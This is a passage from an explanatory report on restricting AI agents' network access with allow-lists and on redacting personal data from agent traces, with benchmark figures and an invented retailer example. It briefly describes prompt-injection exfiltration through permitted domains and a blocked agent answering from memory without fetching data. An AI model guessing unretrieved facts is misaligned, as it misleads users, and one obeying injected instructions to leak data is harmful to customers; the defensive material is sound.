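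A blocked agent may also answer without the information it needed. In the task that required the Hugging Face file, agents had to count the tokens in a dataset. Thirteen runs passed with the correct number, although the list blocked the dataset. The researchers describe one of these runs, in which the agent never retrieved the data, and they suspect that the model had memorised the answer. The retailer's support agent won't have memorised when a parcel will arrive, so it might guess a delivery date if the proxy blocks the tracking page. The software that runs the fetch tool should report the failed lookup in a way that the agent has to pass on to the customer.

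### Measuring cost without measuring security

The researchers measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how well they protect, and no attacker tried to steal data in any of the runs. The 205-domain list was also broad. It included the main code hosts, software registries and cloud services, and it permitted every address ending in amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers store files.

That entry reduced the number of tasks lost to the policy. Two of the six tasks whose reference solutions failed only because of the network became solvable with files from Amazon storage. But an attacker can rent storage there too. A stricter list without this entry would have blocked more leaks and probably more tasks, so the results are best read as the task losses under a broad list for coding agents.

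An allow-list should cause fewer task failures for the retailer's agent than for a coding agent, because the retailer's agent never installs software and its tasks involve a few predictable sites. The main failures would be on tasks like the one in which a manufacturer's manual had moved to an unlisted file host.

### Finding out what an agent needs

People can overestimate or underestimate an agent's network needs. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on a class of logic problems called SAT. The researchers wanted to keep the agents off the internet but let them install packages, so they left the network connected, turned off web search and told the agents not to go online. None of the agents tried to install anything, so the researchers could have cut off the network completely.

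In rig-research's *Agent runtime installs* (2026), a development team describes the opposite mistake. Its planned policy listed only ranges of numeric addresses, which would have broken npm and pip, the standard installers for JavaScript and Python. In its prompt, the team told agents to use both and recommended a third installer, apt-get, which another of its safeguards already blocked. Anyone who changes a network policy therefore also has to check the agent's instructions.

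A ready-made list doesn't remove this work. The reference solutions in Boundary-Bench needed 30 domains, and the 205-domain list contained only nine of them. OpenAI offers preset lists for Codex but warns that finding the right domains may take some trial and error.

A more systematic method is to record an agent's requests before blocking any. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes this for Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and hosting agents. In its example, an invoice agent needs one finance service and one vendor service. The developer writes a policy that allows these two host names and denies everything else by default, then runs the agent in Audit mode to observe its calls. Once the list looks right, the developer switches to Enforced mode and tests one call that the policy should allow and one that it should refuse. Imam recommends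 starting with exact host names because a reviewer can understand them without working out what a wildcard covers. The feature was still in preview in September 2026, and Microsoft did not intend it for production use.

Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* describes a similar audit-only mode, in which the gateway permits all traffic and logs what the policy would have decided. To set up the gateway, an administrator has to turn on at least six Google services, give each agent its own identity, and grant each agent permission for the destinations it may contact. Google also recommends registering each destination individually.

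Audit mode gives no protection while it records. If an injected instruction makes the agent send data to an attacker during this period, the data gets out and the attacker's host appears in the log with the legitimate ones. Turning the whole log into an allow-list would then permanently approve the attacker's host. It's therefore safer to record in a test environment with invented customer data, and to check each host before adding it to the list.

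Recording can also miss rare needs. If a share q of an agent's tasks needs a certain host, the chance that n independent tasks never use it is:

```text
chance of missing the host = (1 − q)^n

q = 1%, n = 100:  0.99^100 ≈ 37%
q = 1%, n = 300:  0.99^300 ≈ 5%
```

So a hundred test conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a parcel carrier that handles 1 per cent of the retailer's orders. The retailer could do better by looking up the carriers in its order records and adding their sites to the tests.

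Microsoft Azure's *Control egress* recommends the reverse order for its sandboxes. The operator first blocks everything except the smallest list of hosts that seems sufficient, then reviews a log of allowed and denied requests and adds hosts. This protects data from the beginning but makes some early tasks fail. This order seems better for an agent that already handles real customer data, and audit mode for one still in testing.

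An operator with a log can test later policy changes without running the agent. AI Agent Assembly, an open-source tool, replays recorded requests through a draft policy and reports what the outcomes would have been. An operator could also run scripts it knows to work under the draft policy, to find most of the likely failures before paying for any agent runs. In Boundary-Bench, 83.5 per cent of the additional failures occurred on the 32 tasks whose reference solutions had failed under the strictest policy.

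### Vetting a domain

A log shows which hosts an agent uses, but not whether they are safe to permit. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) offers a method for deciding. PromptArmor is a security vendor and benefits if customers find allow-lists difficult, but the features it warns about are public and easy to check. Its questions about each domain amount to these:

- Can anyone get their own address under the domain and monitor the requests it receives?
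- Does the service accept uploads to an outsider's account if the agent uses that outsider's key?
- Can the agent submit content to a place on the service that an outsider controls, such as a form?
- Does someone untrustworthy own the domain itself?

A yes to any of them means that an attacker could receive data through the entry. Several very common entries fail.

| Entry | Usual reason for adding it | How an outsider could receive data |
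|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | Install JavaScript packages | The agent publishes a package that the outsider can read |
| github.com | Fetch code | The agent posts to a public repository |
| docs.google.com | Read company documents | The agent submits a form that the outsider created |
| *.amazonaws.com | Reach one storage area | The outsider rents another under the same domain |

Three of these four entries were on the Boundary-Bench list. A company that writes JavaScript can hardly block its coding agent from the npm registry, so vetting often narrows an entry instead of rejecting it. The company could allow only downloads, require its own credentials, or copy approved packages to an internal server that can't contact the internet.

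Wildcards deserve the most suspicion, because strangers may be able to create addresses under them. PromptArmor advises permitting the exact address of the one cloud resource the agent needs. This takes more upkeep, since the address may change when a supplier moves its files. A wildcard is easier to justify when one company controls every name under the domain and doesn't host customers' material.

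### One broad list or many narrow ones

A single allow-list for all agents is easy to maintain, but it lets each agent reach every destination that any of them needs. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a benchmark system in which each task instead declares the domains it needs. A task that declares none gets no general web access. A separate relay carries requests to the model provider and by default blocks the provider's other functions, such as file storage and web search.

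*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, divides the list by extension instead. Each extension declares the hosts it contacts, and the framework narrows the general allow-list to those hosts while the extension runs. It also records any attempt to reach an undeclared host. The retailer's web fetcher could then reach only the carriers and manufacturers, and its ticket tool only the ticket service. Adding a carrier would change only the web fetcher's list. This is manageable with three tools and a few dozen hosts. A software company whose agents work on hundreds of projects would probably need a shared base list, with additions for each project.

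Vendors' presets save time by providing a base list. Docker's *Policies* describes two presets for its agent sandboxes. Balanced permits model providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries, while Locked Down permits only what the operator adds. An operator who chooses Balanced starts with fewer failed tasks but still has to vet its entries.

A correct list can also have the wrong effect because of a related setting. The sample company policy in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lets only administrators extend the network list but contains no domains. According to the handbook, commands in the sandbox therefore have no network access until an administrator adds some. The opposite error appears in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code. The researchers froze a reference table of the product's controls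 on 13 August 2026. Three days later, their own audit found that the table omitted a condition: Claude Code refuses unlisted hosts only when a strict setting or an administrator's lock is on. Administrators could miss this condition too.

Entries also need removing. Few people complain about an entry that is too broad, whereas a missing one produces an error and a request to add it, so lists tend to grow. An old entry can become dangerous when its domain changes hands, as happened in ForcedLeak. The proxy's log helps here because it shows when an agent last used each host. The retailer could keep a short record like this one for every entry:

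```text
Host and path:   files.cdn.example/maker/manuals/*
Method:          GET
Needed for:      manuals that www.maker.example redirects to
Shared host:     yes, other companies store files there
Owner:           support engineering
Last used:       2 December 2026
Remove after:    1 March 2027, unless the owner renews it
```

If each allow-list entry has a removal date, forgotten entries expire by default, but a task will occasionally fail because someone forgot to renew an entry that the agent still needs.

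### Exceptions and who approves them

An agent will eventually need a host that isn't on the list, however carefully the operator builds it. Products handle this differently. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running the OpenClaw agent under restrictions, intercepts the request and shows an operator the host, the port and the program that made it. The operator then approves or denies the request in real time, according to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Lets Operators Control Which Network Endpoints an AI Coding Agent*. This can save a task that would otherwise fail, but someone has to be present, and frequent requests bring back the repetitive approvals that an allow-list is supposed to reduce.

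When Superconductor, a platform for coding agents, blocks a domain, it shows a warning in the chat and offers to keep blocking the domain, permit it for the current ticket, or permit it for the whole project. An exception for one ticket is usually the better choice, because it ends with the work that justified it. Many users will probably prefer to permit the domain for the whole project, because that takes the same effort and spares them later interruptions.

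Agents Playbook is an unsigned guide and so weak evidence of actual practice, but the rules it describes are sensible. Only an administrator can grant an exception, which expires at a set time and leaves a record of every use. Some hosts are also tied to connected services, so when a company disconnects its GitHub account, for example, the permission for GitHub's address disappears too.

The person who wants the task finished has a reason to approve the agent's request to reach a host, and the agent's explanation may come from an injected instruction. The retailer could let a support engineer allow a host for one conversation after checking who owns the host, and require a second person to approve permanent entries and wildcards. The agent should not be able to approve its own requests or edit the list.

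### Staff time and fewer approvals

Practitioners describe the work of running an allow-list but rarely say how many hours it takes. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* (2026), a developer sets up a virtual machine, the open-source proxy Squid with a custom list, and firewall rules that force all traffic through the proxy. That is a lot of setup for one person's coding agents, although a company could share the same design among many users.

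Testing also takes time. Mark Bartlett reports in InsiderLLM's guide *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (November 2026) that two of the set-ups he tried failed without warning. One was supposed to cut off the network but let everything through. The other disrupted the connections of every other user on the machine.

The main saving is fewer approval prompts. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks, and by its figures users approved about 93 per cent of the prompts. It then added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside its workspace and blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent because the agent could do most of its work in the sandbox without asking.

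That figure is limited evidence for allow-lists because it comes from the vendor and covers file and network restrictions together. It counts prompts, so it doesn't show whether users made better decisions about the remaining 16 per cent or whether agents completed as many tasks. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Still, users will probably like a control that removes five out of six interruptions, and they are less likely to turn off a safeguard that makes their work easier.

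A rough calculation compares the saving with the upkeep. All the inputs except the 84 per cent are invented. Suppose the retailer has ten developers who each use a coding agent 220 days a year, see 50 prompts a day and spend five seconds on each prompt.

| Item | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on prompts | 10 people × 42 fewer prompts × 5 seconds × 220 days | 128 |
| Requests for new domains | 3 a week × 20 minutes × 52 weeks | 52 |
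| Reviews of existing entries | 40 entries × 5 minutes × 4 reviews | 13 |

Here the sandbox saves about twice as much time as the list takes to maintain. With two requests for new domains every working day instead of three a week, upkeep would rise to about 160 hours and exceed the time saved. The balance depends mostly on how often the list blocks legitimate work, which is a good reason to spend time on the list before enforcing it. The calculation leaves out the interruptions, which probably distract a developer for more than five seconds, and the extra model spending when agents look for workarounds.

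### What isolation hides from security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers, which monitors programs and files for signs of an attack and alerts the security team. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why their EDR software couldn't monitor the agent. The agent runs in a virtual machine that isolates it from the rest of the computer. This isolation also prevents EDR software from inspecting the programs inside, although the software can detect that a virtual machine is running.

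Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A security team may learn from a log that an agent read a folder it shouldn't have, but too late to stop it. A company whose own rules or customers require live monitoring of every computer might therefore decide not to use Cowork. Anthropic advises builders of similar systems to plan early for discussions about this limitation.

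Virtual machines also have practical drawbacks. They take longer to start than a sandbox that uses the operating system's own controls. In Cowork's original design, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any startup failure left the user with nothing that worked. Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem.

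These drawbacks come from the virtual machine, not the allow-list. An operator can also enforce a list with an operating-system sandbox and an outside proxy. The agent's commands then run as ordinary processes, which EDR software should still be able to watch. However, the agent is less separated from the rest of the computer, because its code shares an operating system with the user's other programs. With either design, the proxy can log every destination the agent tries to reach and send an alert when the agent contacts an unexpected one. The security team can then see network activity live, but not which files the agent opened or what it did with them.

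## What personal data do agent logs hold, and where can it be removed?

An allow-list does not keep customer details out of an agent's logs. To protect those details, an operator has to choose where to remove them and what to replace them with.

### One trace, field by field

Suppose Ana Novak writes to the retailer about a missing parcel and gives only her order number. The support agent looks up the order, tries the carrier's tracking page with the wrong postcode and then the right one, and replies. The table shows what a full trace would record, with personal data in bold.

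| Field | Recorded content |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | Order **48213** hasn't arrived. |
| Lookup arguments | order = **48213** |
| Lookup result | **Ana Novak**; **ana.novak@mail.example**; **14 Quay Road, QX1 4ZZ**; previous address **3 Mill Lane, QX7 2ZZ**; past orders **blood-glucose monitor, child's car seat**; parcel **304918275566** |
| Model's reasoning | **Ana Novak** lives at **QX7 2ZZ**, so use that postcode. |
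| First web address | track.carrier.example/parcels/**304918275566**?postcode=**QX7+2ZZ** |
| Error text | No parcel **304918275566** found for **QX7 2ZZ** |
| Second web address | track.carrier.example/parcels/**304918275566**?postcode=**QX1+4ZZ** |
| Tracking page | Left with **M. Osei, 16 Quay Road** |
| Reply | Hello **Ana**, the carrier left your parcel with **M. Osei** at **16 Quay Road**. |

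Ana typed one number, and the lookup added her name, email address, two postal addresses and past purchases, one of which suggests that somebody in her household has diabetes. The trace also contains the name and address of a neighbour who may never have dealt with the retailer. Developers may overlook the error text and the web addresses, which look like technical data but contain her postcodes.

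The same details also appear several times. OpenTelemetry's field for a model's input holds the whole conversation so far. This run needs four model calls, so Ana's row appears once as the lookup result and again in the input of each of the three later calls. Arize, a monitoring service, adds a second set of fields in another format and keeps the originals, so a trace stored there could hold up to eight copies of the row.

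### How far personal data spreads inside agent systems

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this kind of spread with 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agent needed three. The researchers counted a leak whenever a field that the task didn't require appeared in an answer, a message or another channel, whether or not an outsider received it.

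Five models attempted each task, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator passed work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable traces.

| Where the researchers looked | Traces with unneeded sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Final answer of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer of a pair | 27.2% |
| Shared memory of a pair | 46.7% |
| Messages within a pair | 68.8% |

In 41.7 per cent of traces, the pair's final answer leaked no personal data but its messages or memory did. An operator who checked only the replies to customers would have missed all of these leaks. Half the tasks included an attack, but messages leaked about as often without one (69.3 per cent of traces) as with the strongest kind (66.3 per cent), so most of the copying seems to come from ordinary work.

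A smaller test covered tool arguments and logs, with 100 tasks per model. Tool arguments contained unneeded data in 62 to 86 per cent of tasks, and logs, which included the models' reasoning, contained it more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74 per cent for tool arguments and 85 per cent for logs. These results are less reliable because the 100 tasks were probably not typical. The models almost never leaked data in their final answers to these tasks, but they did so in 3.3 to 47.5 per cent of final answers in the main experiment.

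The models also date from 2024, and messages leaked in 28.1 per cent of traces with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 96.2 per cent with Mistral Large. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any current model.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also report that 82 per cent of the leaks they detected were paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of the diagnostic code. That percentage must come from a small part of the data, because the counts behind it add up to only 226 leaks, although more than 3,400 traces leaked. If the percentage is roughly right, searching a log for exact values would miss most of the personal data.

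Reasoning text may repeat personal data more often than answers do. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models an invented personal detail, such as a phone number, and asked for it. The models repeated the detail in 52.3 per cent of tests on average, and in 86.3 per cent when the prompt also requested step-by-step reasoning. The rate rose from 16.8 to 63.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 56.5 to 99.1 per cent for Llama 3.3. For most models, allowing even a little reasoning had nearly the full effect, so limiting its length would not help much.

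However, the prompts asked for the detail, and the two versions differed in other ways besides the request for reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show how often a support agent would repeat Ana's address unprompted. It is still a good reason to treat the reasoning field as no less sensitive than the lookup result.

### Where copies accumulate

Several systems may keep part or all of Ana's trace.

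| Copy | What it may contain |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The input and output of every model call |
| Application log | Whatever the retailer's code writes, often including error text |
| Monitoring service | The full trace |
| Evaluation set | Runs that engineers saved to test later versions of the agent |
| Proxy log | Host names, or full web addresses if the proxy decrypts traffic |
| Backups | Earlier versions of any of these |

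A proxy that enforces the allow-list also creates a log. If the proxy decrypts traffic and logs full URLs, it also records Ana's postcodes. Evaluation sets are probably the easiest copies to forget. An engineer may export a few interesting failures by hand, and deleting the original traces doesn't delete the export.

The security researcher HD Moore tested what happens to the copies at model providers and the companies that resell access to them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moore's team sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a key to an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider, so any use of a secret showed where it had leaked. Three providers had been breached without knowing it, and some resellers logged prompts. Outsiders used some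 of the cloud credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). This method detects a leak only if somebody tries the secret, so it would not have detected a thief who copied Ana's address from a prompt.

Copied data can also remain unnoticed in datasets. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. A published evaluation set built from unredacted agent traces could have the same problem, although these datasets were not specifically agent traces.

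### Two exposures of AI logs

In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone could read a log server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes image and chatbot apps. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) reports that the server held 116 GB of live logs from three apps, covering about two to seven days. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* reports that the logs contained users' prompts, browser details, and bearer tokens, which can let whoever holds them act as the user. Search engines for connected devices first listed the server in mid-February, so it may have been open for months. If so, keeping only a week of logs would have given little protection, because anyone who returned every few days could have collected them all.

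Cybernews found a larger exposure in October 2026 at the AI company 302.ai, where an open storage area held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that some were customer-support logs about sex dolls, and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, notes that the files also included business documents. In support logs like these, the shop's name can be as sensitive as anything in the message.

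A login page does not protect logs if it accepts any account. The toy company Bondu left more than 50,000 children's chat logs open to anyone with a Gmail account, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Reports of these incidents mainly describe what users typed and what the chatbots answered. A similar exposure of the retailer's traces would also reveal records that customers never mentioned.

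### What OpenTelemetry records by default

An operator can keep much of this personal data out of logs by not recording the text. OpenTelemetry leaves messages unrecorded by default, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* applies the same default to instructions, tool arguments and tool results. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* describes the standard as still in development.

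With these defaults, the trace of Ana's run would show which tools the agent called, how many tokens it used and what class of error occurred, but none of the text fields in the table above. It might also include a conversation identifier, which could be linked to Ana if the retailer stores her messages under the same identifier. Personal data could still enter the logs through a general-purpose web logger that records full web addresses, for example, or code that logs whole error messages.

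The default is also easy to change. In Microsoft's Aspire development tools, *AITelemetryHelpers.cs* leaves out sensitive data by default, but setting one environment variable to "true" includes it. An engineer might do this to investigate a fault and forget to change it back.

According to OpenTelemetry, operators who need the content can record it directly in the trace if they are running a test system or their storage already complies with privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. The retailer's engineers could then see the outline of every run, but only a few people could open the messages.

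Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry recommends that the code for uploading content run whether or not the trace is in the sample. Unless the retailer changes this, the separate store could hold Ana's messages long after the monitoring service has discarded the trace.

### Five points of removal

Early removal keeps personal data out of more copies but is more likely to take away something the agent needs.

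| Point of removal | Who still receives the original text | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The retailer's own tools and software | The agent may lack a detail it needs |
| In the application, before export | The model provider and the application | Slow masking can delay the application |
| In the collector | The model provider, the application and the collector | General rules can delete too much or too little |
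| At ingestion | All of these, and the monitoring service until it redacts | Engineers can't search for a customer's details |
| After storage | Anyone with access before the removal, including people who made copies | Deleting a trace destroys evidence |

**Before the model call**, the simplest measure is to have the tool return only the data the agent needs. To answer Ana, the agent needs her first name, parcel number and current postcode. If the lookup had returned only those, her email address, old address and purchases would never have entered the trace, and the agent couldn't have tried the wrong postcode. This measure doesn't require software that detects personal data.

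If the agent has to read free text, a gateway can filter the text before it reaches the model. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes two kinds of filter. One replaces text that matches a pattern, such as a US phone number. The other uses a second language model to recognise details without a fixed format, such as an address in a sentence, which requires an extra model call per request. If another company hosts the second model, that company also receives the original text. The pattern filter skips the reasoning of the agent's model, because changing it would invalidate a signature that the provider attaches.

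El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter on messages and memory shared between agents in 120 tasks. Leaks in these channels fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly because some agents needed data that the filter had removed. The filter used a list of the sensitive fields in each task, which a real operator would not have for free text.

In a separate comparison, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48 to 1 per cent but left leaks between agents at 31 per cent. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced leaks between agents only to 29 per cent. Langfuse's *PII masking patterns for LLM applications* explains that such instructions are unreliable because they influence the model but don't control what the software stores or sends.

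**In the application**, a masking function can hide personal data in the trace before it leaves the retailer's systems. The model still receives the original text, so the agent works normally. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, recommends starting here and removing known fields by name, with pattern matching as a rough backup for the rest. Since June 2026, its Python software has also been able to mask records from other companies' components, which could previously bypass the application's masking. This approach depends on every team setting it up correctly.

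A product's "redaction" setting needs checking because it may leave personal data in the logs. Once a developer turns on Grafana's version, it removes email addresses and many kinds of secret, but not names, postal addresses or phone numbers. By default, it also leaves users' messages unchanged. It would remove Ana's email address from the lookup result, but leave her name and both postal addresses. Grafana's documentation is inconsistent about whether the tool scans text that the model writes. The retailer could find out by running an invented customer through the system and reading the stored trace.

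**The collector** is a program that gathers records from many applications and forwards them to the monitoring service. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, prefers to redact data in the collector because one set of rules covers every application without code changes. Honeycomb's *Handle sensitive information* points out that the collector can redact data before it leaves the operator's environment.

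OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* lists collector components that delete, hash or shorten chosen fields. One component deletes every field not on a list of permitted fields, the same default-deny principle as an egress allow-list. Lists of forbidden patterns are weaker because they let through any value that nobody has added a pattern for, as happens in a Splunk training exercise.

Rules that match field names work well for a field such as "user.email" but less well for model input, where the whole conversation may be one long piece of text. The collector can delete all of that text or search it for patterns, but it can't pick out a person's name by its field.

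**At ingestion**, the monitoring service redacts what it receives before storing it. Laminar's *PII Redaction for AI Agent Traces* describes a switch that sends the input and output of every step through a redaction model. The switch doesn't change older traces or the user identifier. If the retailer used Ana's email address as her identifier, the address would remain in every trace. Langfuse offers a similar control for companies that host its software themselves, and recommends it when a rule forbids storing unmasked data.

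**After storage**, an operator can scan the logs for personal data that got through and delete it. Langfuse considers this scan necessary in every system, because each earlier measure sometimes misses something. If the scans start finding more, an earlier measure may have stopped working. The operator can delete only the copies they know about, and somebody may have read the data before it was deleted.

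For the retailer, the best combination is probably a lookup tool that returns less data, masking in the application, and a regular scan of stored traces. Redaction at ingestion would add some protection, but only after the monitoring service had received the data.

### What to put in its place

An operator can replace a personal detail in several ways. The table shows what each would do to Ana's email address.

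| Treatment | Result | What a reader of the log can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the field | Nothing | Possibly not even that there was an address |
| Mask part of it | a\*\*\*@mail.example | The first letter and the email provider |
| Hash it | 9f2c71… | Whether two records have the same address |
| Typed placeholder | [EMAIL] | That there was an email address |
| Consistent pseudonym | EMAIL_1 | Which records have the same address |
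| Reversible token | TOKEN_81D4 | The same, and authorised software can restore the address |

A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from the original value. The calculation can't be run backwards, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the codes match. OpenTelemetry warns that this makes hashes reversible in practice when there are few possible values, such as numeric user IDs. The retailer's order numbers have five digits, so a computer could hash all 100,000 of them in well under a second. Email addresses are harder to guess, but somebody with a list of likely customers could hash every address on it.

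Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents such guessing as long as the key stays secret. Either this keyed hash or a table of randomly assigned names can produce consistent pseudonyms. The operator can also limit how long a pseudonym lasts. If pseudonyms change with each run, an engineer can still follow Ana through one trace. Permanent pseudonyms also link her traces from different months.

Another option is to keep only the useful part of a value. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the year of a date, the domain of an email address, or all but the last part of an IP address.

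A reversible token requires a vault, a protected store that links each token to its original value. The model could then write a reply to TOKEN_81D4, and the ticket tool would insert the real address just before sending it. The value can therefore be removed before the model call even when the task needs it. Claude Code's placeholder credentials work on the same principle. But the vault becomes a valuable target, and anyone who can use it can undo the redaction. Some products, like Grafana, deliberately store no link from their placeholders to the original values, so a process that needs the real value, such as a refund, has to use another system.

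### The example trace after two treatments

The next table shows Ana's trace with typed placeholders and with consistent pseudonyms. It assumes that the software finds every name, number and address.

| Field | Typed placeholders | Consistent pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Order [ORDER] hasn't arrived. | Order ORDER_1 hasn't arrived. |
| Lookup arguments | order = [ORDER] | order = ORDER_1 |
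| Lookup result | [NAME]; [EMAIL]; [STREET], [POSTCODE]; previous address [STREET], [POSTCODE]; past orders blood-glucose monitor, child's car seat; parcel [PARCEL] | NAME_1; EMAIL_1; STREET_1, POSTCODE_1; previous address STREET_2, POSTCODE_2; past orders blood-glucose monitor, child's car seat; parcel PARCEL_1 |
| Model's reasoning | [NAME] lives at [POSTCODE], so use that postcode. | NAME_1 lives at POSTCODE_2, so use that postcode. |
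| First web address | track.carrier.example/parcels/[PARCEL]?postcode=[POSTCODE] | track.carrier.example/parcels/PARCEL_1?postcode=POSTCODE_2 |
| Error text | No parcel [PARCEL] found for [POSTCODE] | No parcel PARCEL_1 found for POSTCODE_2 |
| Second web address | track.carrier.example/parcels/[PARCEL]?postcode=[POSTCODE] | track.carrier.example/parcels/PARCEL_1?postcode=POSTCODE_1 |
| Tracking page | Left with [NAME], [STREET] | Left with NAME_2, STREET_3 |
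| Reply | Hello [NAME], the carrier left your parcel with [NAME] at [STREET]. | Hello NAME_1, the carrier left your parcel with NAME_2 at STREET_3. |

With typed placeholders, the two web addresses look identical, so an engineer can't tell why one failed and the other worked. The pseudonyms show that the agent first used the postcode of the previous address, but only if the software treats "QX7 2ZZ" and "QX7+2ZZ" as the same postcode, and "Ana" and "Ana Novak" as the same person.

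Both versions still contain the blood-glucose monitor and the car seat, because neither is a name, number or address. Engineers don't need past orders to investigate a late parcel, so the retailer should drop that field.

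## How well do automatic redactors find personal data, and what do they cost to run?

The two redacted versions of Ana's trace show what software would produce if it found every name, number and address. Real detectors miss some personal data and flag some text that isn't personal. Published scores vary widely, even for the same detector, which can score 96 per cent on one test and below 50 per cent on another.

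### How each kind of detector works

The simplest detector is a list of patterns, usually written as regular expressions (regex), that describe the shape of a string. A pattern for email addresses, for example, matches some text, an @ sign and a domain. A pattern can also require certain words nearby. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one that replaces a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so employment dates stay readable.

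Some identifiers include a checksum, a digit calculated from the others, which helps software reject unrelated numbers of the same length. For payment cards, the software doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the resulting digits, and tests whether the total is a multiple of ten. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes. About one random number in ten also passes. The check can also discard real data, because a card number with one mistyped digit usually fails but still reveals the other digits. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore built a detector that flags anything the text presents as a card number and leaves checksums to later software.

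Names have no fixed shape, so patterns can't find them. If the operator knows whose record the agent is handling, the software can search for that person's name. Yashwant and colleagues call this a known-entity rule. In the example trace, it would find "Ana Novak" but not her neighbour, M. Osei.

A **named-entity model** learns from text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations. It recognises them from spelling and nearby words, so it can find names that were not in that text. spaCy, an open-source language library, includes several of these models. **Presidio**, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, uses patterns, checksums and context words to find structured identifiers and, by default, a spaCy model to find names.

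A **token classifier** labels every token in a text, and developers can train one to recognise names, phone numbers and account numbers. GLiNER models are related, but the operator supplies the categories in words, such as "email address", each time the model runs.

A **general language model** needs only a prompt that describes what to find. It usually writes out a list of matches, which other software then locates in the original text. It makes the best use of context, but it is slow, and a badly formed list can leave the whole text unredacted.

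### Privacy Filter, from tokens to redactions

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token classifier that anyone can download, in April 2026. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. It began as a small language model that predicted the next token. OpenAI replaced its output layer with one that predicts labels, and changed the model so that each token's label can depend on the text before and after it.

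The model has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a passage and for a passage of one token. With one more label for ordinary text, that makes 33. In one pass, the model gives every token a score for each label. If each word were one token, the best labels for a short sentence would be:

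```text
Ana      begin person
Novak    end person
lives    ordinary text
at       ordinary text
14       begin address
Quay     inside address
Road     end address
```

Choosing the best label for each token separately could produce an impossible sequence, such as an address that ends without beginning. A decoder therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, to find the highest-scoring valid sequence. The result is a set of continuous passages, called spans, that other software can mask or replace. Operators can adjust the decoder to start redactions more readily, which finds more personal data but also flags more ordinary text.

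They can't change the categories without training the model further. Purchases such as Ana's blood-glucose monitor fit none of the eight.

### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the real personal data that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

```text
recall    = found / (found + missed)
precision = found / (found + false alarms)
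F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter achieves 98.04 per cent recall and 94.04 per cent precision (an F1 of 96 per cent) on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts in six languages. Two outside evaluations found much lower scores on other data. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the model on 32 datasets. In *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, Steele (2026) tested it on more than 500 real documents. Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a competing redactor.

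| Test of Privacy Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, by OpenAI | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| AI4Privacy, general synthetic text, by Uppala | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Kiji, customer support in English, by Uppala | 46% | 84% | 60% |
| SPY, medical and legal questions, by OpenAI | 41% | 80% | 54% |
| SPY, medical questions only, by Uppala | 32% | 82% | 46% |
| Web pages, by Steele | about 80% | 10% | about 18% |

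### Why one model gets such different scores

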